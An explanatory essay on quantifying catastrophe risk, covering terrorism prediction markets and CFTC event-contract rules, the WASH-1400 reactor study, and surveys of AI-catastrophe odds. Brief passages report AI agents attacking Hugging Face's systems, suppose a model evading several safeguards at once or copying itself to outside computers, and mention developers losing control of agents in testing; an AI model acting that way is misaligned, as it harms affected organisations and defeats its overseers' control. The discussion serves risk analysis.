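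Hanson later studied the press coverage and concluded that better-informed articles were more favourable to PAM. He tested whether signs that a writer knew more, such as citing someone with first-hand knowledge of the project, went with a kinder portrayal. He was a party to the dispute, but the finding is plausible, since a reporter who learned about the quarterly forecasts would have found the project less shocking. Another explanation is that the people with first-hand knowledge were mostly the designers and their colleagues, so reporters who spoke to them heard the case for the market from its advocates. Even if knowledge did change reporters' minds, it came too late to save the project, because the Defense Department cancelled it before most of them had written anything.

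### Forecasting tournaments without bets

The idea that many people's judgements could improve intelligence forecasts survived. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament between university teams. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as wars, elections and changes of leader. The organisers scored them on the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores were better. A forecaster who said 80% scored 0.04 if the event occurred and 0.64 if it didn't. Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team and called their most accurate volunteers superforecasters.

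Many of the questions were as grim as PAM's. One even asked whether Swiss or French investigators would find raised levels of the poison polonium in the remains of Arafat, who had died in 2004. The tournament caused no scandal like the one over PAM. The most obvious difference is that the volunteers were paid a flat amount for taking part, so none of them stood to gain from a death. The tournament was also presented as research on judgement, and it didn't belong to Poindexter. This is suggestive evidence that people had objected more to the betting than to the probabilities.

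The government doesn't seem to have lost much accuracy by dropping the bets. Pavel Atanasov and other members of the winning team randomly assigned more than 2,400 forecasters to either a market or a poll. Traders competed to earn the most play money, while poll members stated probabilities. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll. But polls of forecasters working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the average for systematic errors. Because the market used only play money, the experiment provides little evidence about whether larger stakes would have attracted better information. It does show that an agency can get good forecasts of political violence without letting anyone profit from it.

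The method works for events that happen, or fail to happen, within a year or so. PAM and the tournament both dealt with such events, so neither offers much help with an unprecedented catastrophe decades away.

### The 2010 law and the bets on Maduro

Congress addressed private markets in the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. The law lets the CFTC block an event contract, the legal term for a contract traded on a prediction market, if it is contrary to the public interest and involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or anything illegal under federal or state law. The CFTC may also add similar activities to this list. In 2011 it went further than the law required. According to the law firm Cahill, it banned contracts in all five categories without defining the categories or specifically requiring any analysis of the public interest.

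Exchanges had little wish to test the ban on contracts about killing. IATP, a policy institute that follows agricultural markets, remarked that none had proposed a contract on an assassination, because it would be morally repugnant even if some investors could profit. The early disputes were about elections. In 2024 the exchange Kalshi persuaded a federal court that a contract on which party controls Congress doesn't involve "gaming". That year the CFTC also proposed declaring every contract in the five categories contrary to the public interest, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2026 under a new chairman, Michael Selig.

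By then the markets were far larger than PAM, with more than $25 billion traded in 2025 on exchanges registered with the CFTC. People could also bet on war, especially on exchanges abroad. In January 2026 a trader on Polymarket made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. Many people suspected that the trader had inside knowledge of the operation.

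If the trader did know, the bet carried real information, the kind prediction markets are meant to gather. But the government had good reason to keep that information secret, and a rise in the price could have warned Maduro.

### The CFTC's reasons

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed new rules, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which dropped the automatic ban but called contracts on terrorism, assassination and war "highly likely" to be against the public interest. Its reasons were close to those of 2003. The CFTC argued that ordinary traders can't see secret intelligence, so prices may not match the true odds. People with access to secrets might sell them or trade on them, and attackers could mislead the authorities with false bets or commit violence to collect a payout. The agency also said that experts who discover a plot should tell the police.

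The CFTC argued both that these contracts carry very little information and that insiders might leak secrets through them. These claims are compatible, because a price can be uninformative nearly all the time and then suddenly reveal a military operation when an insider trades on it.

The CFTC also gave a purely moral reason, writing that it is against the public interest "to profit from the potential assassination of a human being". This objection would apply even to a market with accurate prices, no leaks and tiny stakes. Wyden and Dorgan made the same objection, and a federal regulator has now put it in writing as a ground for blocking a contract.

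Under the proposal, a contract "involves" one of the five activities if an occurrence within that activity determines who gets paid. A contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz therefore involves war, but a contract on how much oil passes through the strait does not, although a war would change that amount, and neither does a contract on the price of oil.

People can therefore still profit from a war, and on a much larger scale than PAM allowed, as long as their contract is based only on the war's effects. This would be a strange place to draw the line if the only aim were to remove the reward for violence, since someone able to start a war could make a fortune from oil. The line is there partly because the law refers to the event on which a contract is based, and partly because airlines and shipping companies need to protect themselves against changes in the oil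 price. It also matches what people find offensive, because a bet on oil, unlike a bet on an attack, has an ordinary commercial meaning.

The CFTC also tried to stop exchanges from hiding a forbidden event in vague wording. A contract on whether Maduro is out of office by a certain date involves assassination, because killing him is one way to settle it. The exchange can avoid this by listing which ways of leaving office count, such as losing an election, resigning or dying naturally.

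### The final rule of 4 December 2026

The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), a newsletter for investors, reports that the rule kept the test based on how a contract settles. According to *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (EconoTimes, 2026), the agency expects to find that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

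A review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing. The CFTC sends the exchange its concerns in writing by day 15, and the exchange has until day 30 to propose changes or safeguards. The CFTC may issue a final order by day 90, and if it doesn't, the contract may stay listed. PAM's designers had one day and were asked no questions. A procedure like this would have given them the chance to explain that the Arafat contract was decorative and to remove it from the screen.

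It would not have saved everything they wanted. Going by the wording and examples of the June proposal, PAM could have kept its markets in economic growth, world trade and US output. A market on whether American troops would leave Saudi Arabia would probably also have been acceptable, because the CFTC didn't count routine deployments as war. The markets in military activity and in casualties of war and terrorism would almost certainly have failed. So would many of the combinations, since the point of them was to show how policy affects violence. (PAM was a government project, so this comparison is only about how a private exchange with the same contracts would fare.)

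### A contract on an AI disaster

AI disasters are not among the five activities. The CFTC's treatment of a contract on an AI disaster would depend on how the disaster happened and how carefully the exchange described it. The judgements in this table are inferences from the June proposal, and the final rule may have changed some of its wording.

| The contract pays out if | Likely treatment | Reason |
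|---|---|---|
| A political group uses AI to shut down a power grid | Blocked | The CFTC counts cyberattacks of this kind as terrorism |
| AI agents break into a named company's computers | Probably blocked | Breaking into computers is generally illegal |
| AI causes the deaths of a million people, by any route | Probably blocked | War and terrorism are among the possible routes |
| AI causes a million deaths by accident, with war, terrorism and crime excluded | Outside the five categories | An accident need not involve any of them |
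| A court finds OpenAI liable for the attack on Hugging Face | Outside the five categories | A court's judgment is a lawful act |
| Reported cybercrimes using AI exceed a certain number in a year | Probably allowed | The CFTC accepts contracts on general crime rates |

The second row is less certain than the first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any known political motive, so a similar attack would probably not be terrorism. Whether it counted as "unlawful activity" might depend on whether a person or company had broken the law. California's lawsuit over the July attack is partly about that question.

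The accident contract shows that the rule isn't a general ban on profiting from death. An exchange could offer bets on a million accidental deaths without triggering the special review, although the contract would still have to meet the ordinary listing requirements, and the CFTC could add a new category. But the exclusions would make the price less useful. They would leave out terrorists who use AI to make a weapon and armies that lose control of one, which are among the dangers a government would most want to know about. They would also make the contract hard to settle, because someone would have to establish whether the AI had acted by itself or on a person's orders, and a disaster on this scale might have destroyed the evidence.

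The CFTC's worry about inside information also applies to AI. Staff at a few companies know the most about what the newest systems can do and how well the safeguards work. If they could trade, the public might learn something valuable from the price, but staff could also profit from hiding a fault or causing one. Barring them would leave only traders who know much less. The CFTC's argument that people who know of a terrorist danger should report it rather than bet on it is at least as strong for AI, provided that someone will listen.

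### Why a bet on extinction reveals nothing

No rule is needed to prevent a useful market in human extinction. Consider a contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2036. If that happens, nobody is left to collect the dollar. If it doesn't happen, the contract pays nothing. Its value to the buyer is:

(chance of extinction × $0) + (chance of survival × $0) = $0

The price of a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct shouldn't depend on the chance of extinction. No one could collect, so a person who thinks the chance is 50% and a person who thinks it is one in a million should both refuse to pay anything. The price of the opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, wouldn't reveal their beliefs either, because that contract pays in every case where anyone can be paid. A price near zero for the extinction contract is therefore not evidence that the risk is low.

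Traders might still pay a few cents, hoping to resell the contract after frightening news. The price would then reflect guesses about other people's guesses, and no final payment would tie it to the actual outcome.

The problem is smaller for lesser catastrophes, but it remains. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills 10% of humanity. A trader thinks there is a 5% chance of this, but that if it happens, there is only a 40% chance that they will be alive, the exchange will still be open and a dollar will be of any use to them. The contract is worth about 2 cents to this trader, so its price would suggest a 2% chance instead of 5%. The price would understate the probability of a worse disaster even more, because the trader would be less likely to collect and use the money.

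Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, but people who disagree about the risk can still bet if the doubter pays first, so the other person can spend the money before the predicted end. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. If AI hasn't ended the world by 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

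This is a loan that the borrower repays only if humanity survives, and its terms depend on interest as well as on the odds. The deal breaks even for the borrower when:

$100 = (1 − p) × $200 ÷ (1 + r)¹³

Here p is the chance of extinction and r is the yearly interest rate, above inflation, at which the borrower values money now over money later. If r is zero, the deal is worthwhile only if the borrower thinks extinction is at least 50% likely. That threshold falls to about 27% if r is 3%, and to about 6% if r is 5%. At 5.5%, someone with no fear of AI would be willing to take the money, because it is a loan at a fair price. Yudkowsky has made his views clear in other ways, but an observer who saw only the terms of the bet could not tell whether the borrower expected extinction or needed cash.

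## Published odds of a nuclear reactor accident

The American nuclear regulator needed the odds of a reactor disaster but had no market prices or past meltdowns to base them on. In 1975 it published an estimate that engineers had calculated from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Just over three years later it withdrew its endorsement of the most widely read part of the study, though it now uses the same kind of calculation routinely.

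The study, WASH-1400, began at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 a government laboratory had estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts and put the odds at about one in a million per year for each reactor. It conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but until the late 1960s engineers had no accepted way to show it. In 1972 the AEC appointed Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a new study. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. By the time it was ready, the NRC, a new agency,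 had replaced the AEC as regulator.

### How the study built a probability

American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, in which fuel overheats and could release large amounts of radioactivity. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains that Rasmussen's team therefore split the accident into steps and estimated the odds of each.

An event tree works forwards from a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe. The tree branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. Four systems give 16 paths, but many are impossible. For example, the emergency cooling can't work if the electricity fails.

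A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to its possible causes. For example, the safety systems lose power if either the alternating current that drives their pumps or the direct current that runs their controls fails. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so the analysts multiply the chances of those two failures. They continue down the tree until they reach parts whose failures people have counted.

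To get the odds of a whole accident, they multiply along one path of the event tree. Suppose that a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, fails early in one melt out of ten. (These two figures are invented.) With the 0.002 chance of losing power, the yearly odds of a burst pipe, a melted core and an early release are:

0.001 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0000002, or 1 in 5 million

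This assumes the failures are independent. If the event that bursts the pipe, such as an earthquake, also cuts the power one time in ten, the middle figure rises to about 0.1 and the odds become 1 in 100,000, fifty times worse. Rasmussen's team knew about such common causes and tried to allow for them.

### As unlikely as a meteorite

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors expected in the United States by 1980, that meant a 1-in-200 chance each year of a melt somewhere in the country. Most melts would kill nobody. To estimate the odds of worse outcomes, the study used 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and number of people nearby.

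The executive summary compared the results with other dangers. A hurricane would kill 1,000 or more Americans about once in 25 years, and a plane crash would do so once in 2,000 years. An accident at one of the 100 reactors would do so once in a million years, as often as a meteorite hitting a populated area. The summary put the chance of a person living near a reactor dying in an accident there at 1 in 5 billion per year.

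These comparisons, including the one with meteorites, left out most of the harm because they counted only people who would die soon after the accident. By the team's figures, an accident with odds of one in a million per reactor-year would kill fewer than ten people straight away. In the same summary, the team estimated that such an accident would also cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Thirty years at that rate would mean about 5,000 cancers.

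Rasmussen's team left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge whether the risk was acceptable. In its press release, however, the NRC called the study "soundly based and impressive" and the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks".

### What the Lewis committee found

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the study's odds of a core melt were too high or too low. Some of the study's errors exaggerated the danger. For example, it gave operators no credit for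 improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Other errors, such as its poor treatment of failures with a common cause, made reactors look safer. The group also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed.

But the committee was certain that the study had understated its margin of error, though it could not say by how much. Rasmussen's team had said that its accident probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

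Operating experience did little to narrow the range. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. If the true risk were 1 in 100 per reactor-year, a clean record would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The record could therefore rule out a risk much higher than 1 in 100, but the study's figure was 200 times lower than that, and the evidence for the lower figure came from its fault and event trees. Frank von Hippel, a member of the review group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in odds well below the limit set by experience.

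The nuclear industry was more confident in the study's figures. Its research institute, EPRI, held that they were probably pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four, according to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*.

The committee called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report" and thought it played down the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty about their odds. It also found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not review them properly. But it judged event and fault trees sound and told the NRC to use them more.

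On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare one design or accident with another. They had to state the wide uncertainty when comparing reactors with other dangers, and to send the Lewis report with every copy of the study.

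Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these risks too little attention. The accident revived interest in the study because its trees had shown the right weaknesses, whatever the errors in its final number.

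### The 1986 safety goals

A presidential commission on the accident told the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the six years of work that followed. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, proposed trial limits in 1980. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published draft goals for public comment in 1982, revised them, and tested them for two years before adopting the final version in August 1986. This was far more consultation than had preceded WASH-1400's comparison with meteorites, though the workshop participants were mostly specialists or campaigners.

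The final policy has two numerical goals:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

WASH-1400 reported that about 1 American in 1,600 died in an accident each year, so the NRC's first goal allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.6 million. That is about 3,000 times the study's estimate of 1 in 5 billion for people living near reactors, although those within a mile would face more danger than most. The estimate could therefore have been too low by a large factor and reactors would still have met the goal.

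Because the goals limit the risk to an individual, they don't depend on how many people might die at once. A plant beside a city and a plant in a desert can meet them with the same odds of an accident. The advisory committee had also proposed limits on total deaths, with extra weight for accidents that killed many people, but neither became a numerical goal.

The NRC also dropped two numbers from its drafts. One was a price of $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation avoided. A person-rem is one unit of dose received by one person. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, had equated $100 per person-rem with $1 million per life saved, so the NRC's figure implied about $10 million per life saved. The advisory committee had warned that cost-benefit analysis might come to dominate safety decisions.

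The other was a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year on core melts. With 100 reactors, that limit would allow an average of one melt a century, or about a one-in-three chance of at least one in 40 years. In its 1986 policy, the NRC instead said it would seek "reasonable assurance" that no such accident would happen, and warned that a core melt could "erode public confidence". The NRC may not have wanted to announce how many meltdowns it would tolerate. The advisory committee recommended the 1-in-10,000 limit again in 1987, and NRC staff later adopted it as a working benchmark.

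### Accident odds in licensing now

The safety goals are not binding rules, and meeting them is not enough to get a plant licensed. Under the NRC's older licensing rules, applicants mainly have to meet detailed engineering requirements, supported by calculations of accident risk. The newer Part 53 rules make such calculations central to deciding which equipment matters most for safety and how to plan for emergencies, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Applicants can choose between the old and new rules, and Part 53 also accepts some other systematic risk assessments, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

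The NRC has also changed how it checks the numbers. In 1989 it appointed an outside committee to review the second draft of WASH-1400's successor, a study of five plants, and waited for the committee's report before completing the final version, as Taylor (1990) told the commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*.

But the old conflict of interest may be returning. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that an executive order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC announced it would confine the advisory committee's reviews to new designs and important safety issues, partly to meet the order's licensing deadlines. This may be a sensible use of the experts' time, but it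 also means fewer independent checks as the calculations gain influence.

### The accident record

About 100 American reactors have run for some 45 years, or around 4,500 reactor-years, with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. If the risk of a melt is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, as the study estimated, the chance of at least one in that time is about 20%. One melt is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was too low. It is roughly what we would expect at 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, as the study had predicted for most melts.

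The worldwide record looks worse. Over roughly 20,000 reactor-years, the 1975 figure implies about one meltdown, but at least five reactors have melted down, including one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. But Fukushima illustrates the common-cause failures that worried Lewis and colleagues. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the resulting tsunami flooded its diesel generators.

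Near-accidents offer another check on the published odds, and there are many more of them than accidents. In 1982 the NRC published a study of 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979. According to *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, the study identified 169 events that could have led to core damage and classified 52 of them as significant. It ranked Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

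### What the critics rejected

This history may show that the public found it offensive to put odds on a nuclear disaster, or that critics rejected overconfident numbers from an agency that wanted reactors built.

The second reading fits the evidence better. The Lewis committee criticised the error margins, the data and the summary, but asked for more calculations of this kind. The NRC later published numerical goals after consultation and a trial. If people had objected mainly to the numbers themselves, better review and wider error margins should not have helped much. Later critics have objected on similar grounds. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC was cutting safety margins based on "incomplete and inaccurate" assessments, and asked it to correct the faults before cutting them further.

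Some people may still have objected because the numbers offended them. Most of the documented critics were experts, politicians and campaigners, and ordinary people may have had other reasons for objecting. The public may tolerate the numbers now only because few people read licence applications, or because reactor odds, like some taboo trade-offs, have come to seem routine. The NRC's revision of its draft goals is also consistent with a concern about appearances, since it kept the reassuring comparison with everyday risks but dropped the price of radiation and the tolerable rate of meltdowns.

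### What reactors have that advanced AI lacks

Lewis and colleagues listed what the method needs, including adequate failure data and a deep understanding of how the system works. Reactor engineers had both, because they could count failures of pumps and valves and had the plans of the two plants that WASH-1400 used as models. They also knew that a large release required melted fuel, so they could ignore most other faults.

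AI developers have no comparable list of parts, because they train a model instead of assembling it from components with known failure rates. They can't yet trace most of its behaviour to particular parts, and they don't know every route by which it could cause a catastrophe. Common causes are also a greater problem than in a reactor, whose parts don't try to defeat its safeguards. A model that is trying to get round one safeguard may try to get round the others. Anyone who proposes a numerical risk threshold for AI, similar to the NRC's goals, has to explain how a developer could show that it had met the threshold.

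Expert judgement can fill some gaps, but Lewis and colleagues thought it reliable only when the judges had long experience of the system in question. They gave the example of horse racing, where the final betting odds closely match the results over many races. Experts estimating the odds of an AI catastrophe lack comparable experience, because they have not observed many such catastrophes.

Where data are poor, the committee advised, analysts can still draw the trees to see how an accident might unfold, and should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" the rest. An AI developer could do this today, for example by listing every safeguard that would have to fail before an agent could copy itself to outside computers, and asking which of them a single fault would disable. Near-accidents could later supply some of the missing numbers. If OpenAI published full details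 of the times it lost control of its agents in testing, outsiders could count how often each safeguard failed, and how often several failed together.

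## Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Researchers have no failure records for AI catastrophes like those for pumps and valves, so they ask people to estimate the odds and have recently begun to ask AI models too.

### Who asks, and what they ask

Universities and research groups produced all the main surveys and forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group, published a survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, which Philip Tetlock helped organise. In 2026, FRI published forecasts from LEAP, a standing panel of people, and AIRO, a group of AI models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported a study by MIT and the University of Queensland.

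No government ran any of these surveys or forecasts, though officials took part. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's panel included national policymakers and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. Governments may have asked for such figures privately. They know how, since American intelligence agencies paid for the 2011 forecasting tournament.

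| Exercise | Who answered | What had to happen | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| FRI tournament, 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| MIT and Queensland study, 2025 | 34 to 163 experts for each risk | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
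| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Death of more than 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Four AI models | Death of at least 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |

All the answers are medians except the MIT study's, which is a mean. Only LEAP and AIRO asked nearly the same question, so only their figures are comparable. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, far below the 10% in the last two rows. The AI Impacts question can't be ranked as stricter or looser than the others because it includes AI permanently taking power from people, which could happen without any deaths.

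### Researchers and superforecasters, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts asked researchers three questions about extinction or disempowerment. One was about "future AI advances" in general, another was about people's inability to control advanced AI, and a third set a deadline of 100 years. The first, which has the most answers on record, produced the median of 5% in the table. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A journalist could report either 5% or 16% as the researchers' view, although the researchers disagreed widely.

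The answer also depends on who is asked. When organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to their audience, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to the audience having chosen to attend, but also to changed wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and two years of progress in AI.

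FRI's tournament required more work of its participants. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts, explained them, and earned rewards for persuading each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other after four months of discussion. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of the AI experts putting the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter putting it at 12% or more.

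FRI then brought together 22 people from the two camps. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from different views about how the world works that had little to do with AI.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low extinction figure, to the extent that it rested on an expectation of slow progress.

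But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. The more accurate forecasters did not lean towards either high or low estimates of existential risk. The record so far gives no good reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the format suits existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run events are hard to find.

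### The expert panel of 2026

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes the round of May and June 2026. FRI asked for the chance that AI would directly kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. It also asked how likely this would be if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and if it were rapid, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

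| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI described this as a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Pessimists and optimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a larger one could kill 10% of humanity.

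FRI also asked about those smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%. So the superforecasters, who in 2022 were far less worried than the experts about extinction, think AI will probably cause a serious disaster, but they seem to doubt that one would grow large enough to threaten everyone.

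Even FRI misreported its panel's answers in an earlier LEAP report, which it has since corrected. The report presented one figure as the experts' probability that AI progress would be rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The two can differ a lot. For example, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and that everyone will recognise it if it comes, should expect that percentage to be close to either 0 or 100.

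### A million deaths or $100 billion

The MIT and Queensland study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, then revise their own. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no part in the analysis.

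For each of 24 risks, experts in that risk divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was over the next five years. Assuming no extra precautions, they gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the risks. The highest were dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. With "pragmatic" precautions, which the experts had to imagine for themselves, both fell to 12%.

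The scale may have raised these figures. An expert who had no idea what to expect and spread the points evenly would give each level 20 points, very close to the highest result. The experts weren't all doing this, since the averages differed between risks. Researchers could test how much the choice of levels affects the results by splitting "catastrophic" into two levels and seeing whether the combined total went up.

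The threshold is also easy to misread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". In the study, a loss of $100 billion would have met the threshold even if nobody died, and a bad hurricane can do that much damage. FRI made a similar mistake when it launched AIRO. It reported Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" as a 25% chance of extinction.

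Saeri and colleagues were more careful about comparisons, warning that forecasting tournaments had produced much lower figures, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, partly because those tournaments asked about some 800 million deaths. They acknowledged that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that some may have pictured deaths and others financial losses. They also wrote that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. It is fair to call a 10% chance of a million deaths intolerable, but it is not obvious that the same is true of a 10% chance of losing $100 billion.

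### Forecasts by AI models

Every week, FRI asks AI models for the odds of an AI catastrophe as part of its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). It uses the four models that score highest on an index of general ability, with no more than one from each family. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) lists the first four as GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. FRI publishes the median, which is the average of the middle two forecasts. AIRO also covers smaller harms, for which FRI converts deaths into dollars, but the catastrophe question counts only deaths.

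On 10 September 2026, the models' forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 was slightly higher than that of LEAP's experts. For 2050, it was three times as high. If no catastrophe has happened by the end of 2030, the models' medians imply a yearly risk of about 0.29% until 2050 and 0.14% from then until 2100. The experts' medians imply about 0.09% and then 0.06%, a lower risk that also falls less sharply after 2050.

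The models' estimates differed widely around the median. Opus 5's estimate was 1.5% by 2050, while GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. Removing or replacing two models could have changed the median substantially.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked far more models (241) the AI Impacts question word for word, without letting them search the web. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. The 10% is twice the researchers' 5%, but it can't be compared with AIRO's 6% because the question Kauk used covers disempowerment and has no deadline.

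The agreement between the models shouldn't be counted as 241 independent opinions. Kauk found that 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and thought the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published polls. That would explain the narrow range of answers, but it doesn't easily explain why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher ones. The answers rose from 7% for a typical model at the lowest price to 13.2% at the highest.

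### Percentages against "1 in N"

The way a survey elicits estimates can affect them more than the choice of respondents. During its tournament, FRI also surveyed 912 American college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample examples of low probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

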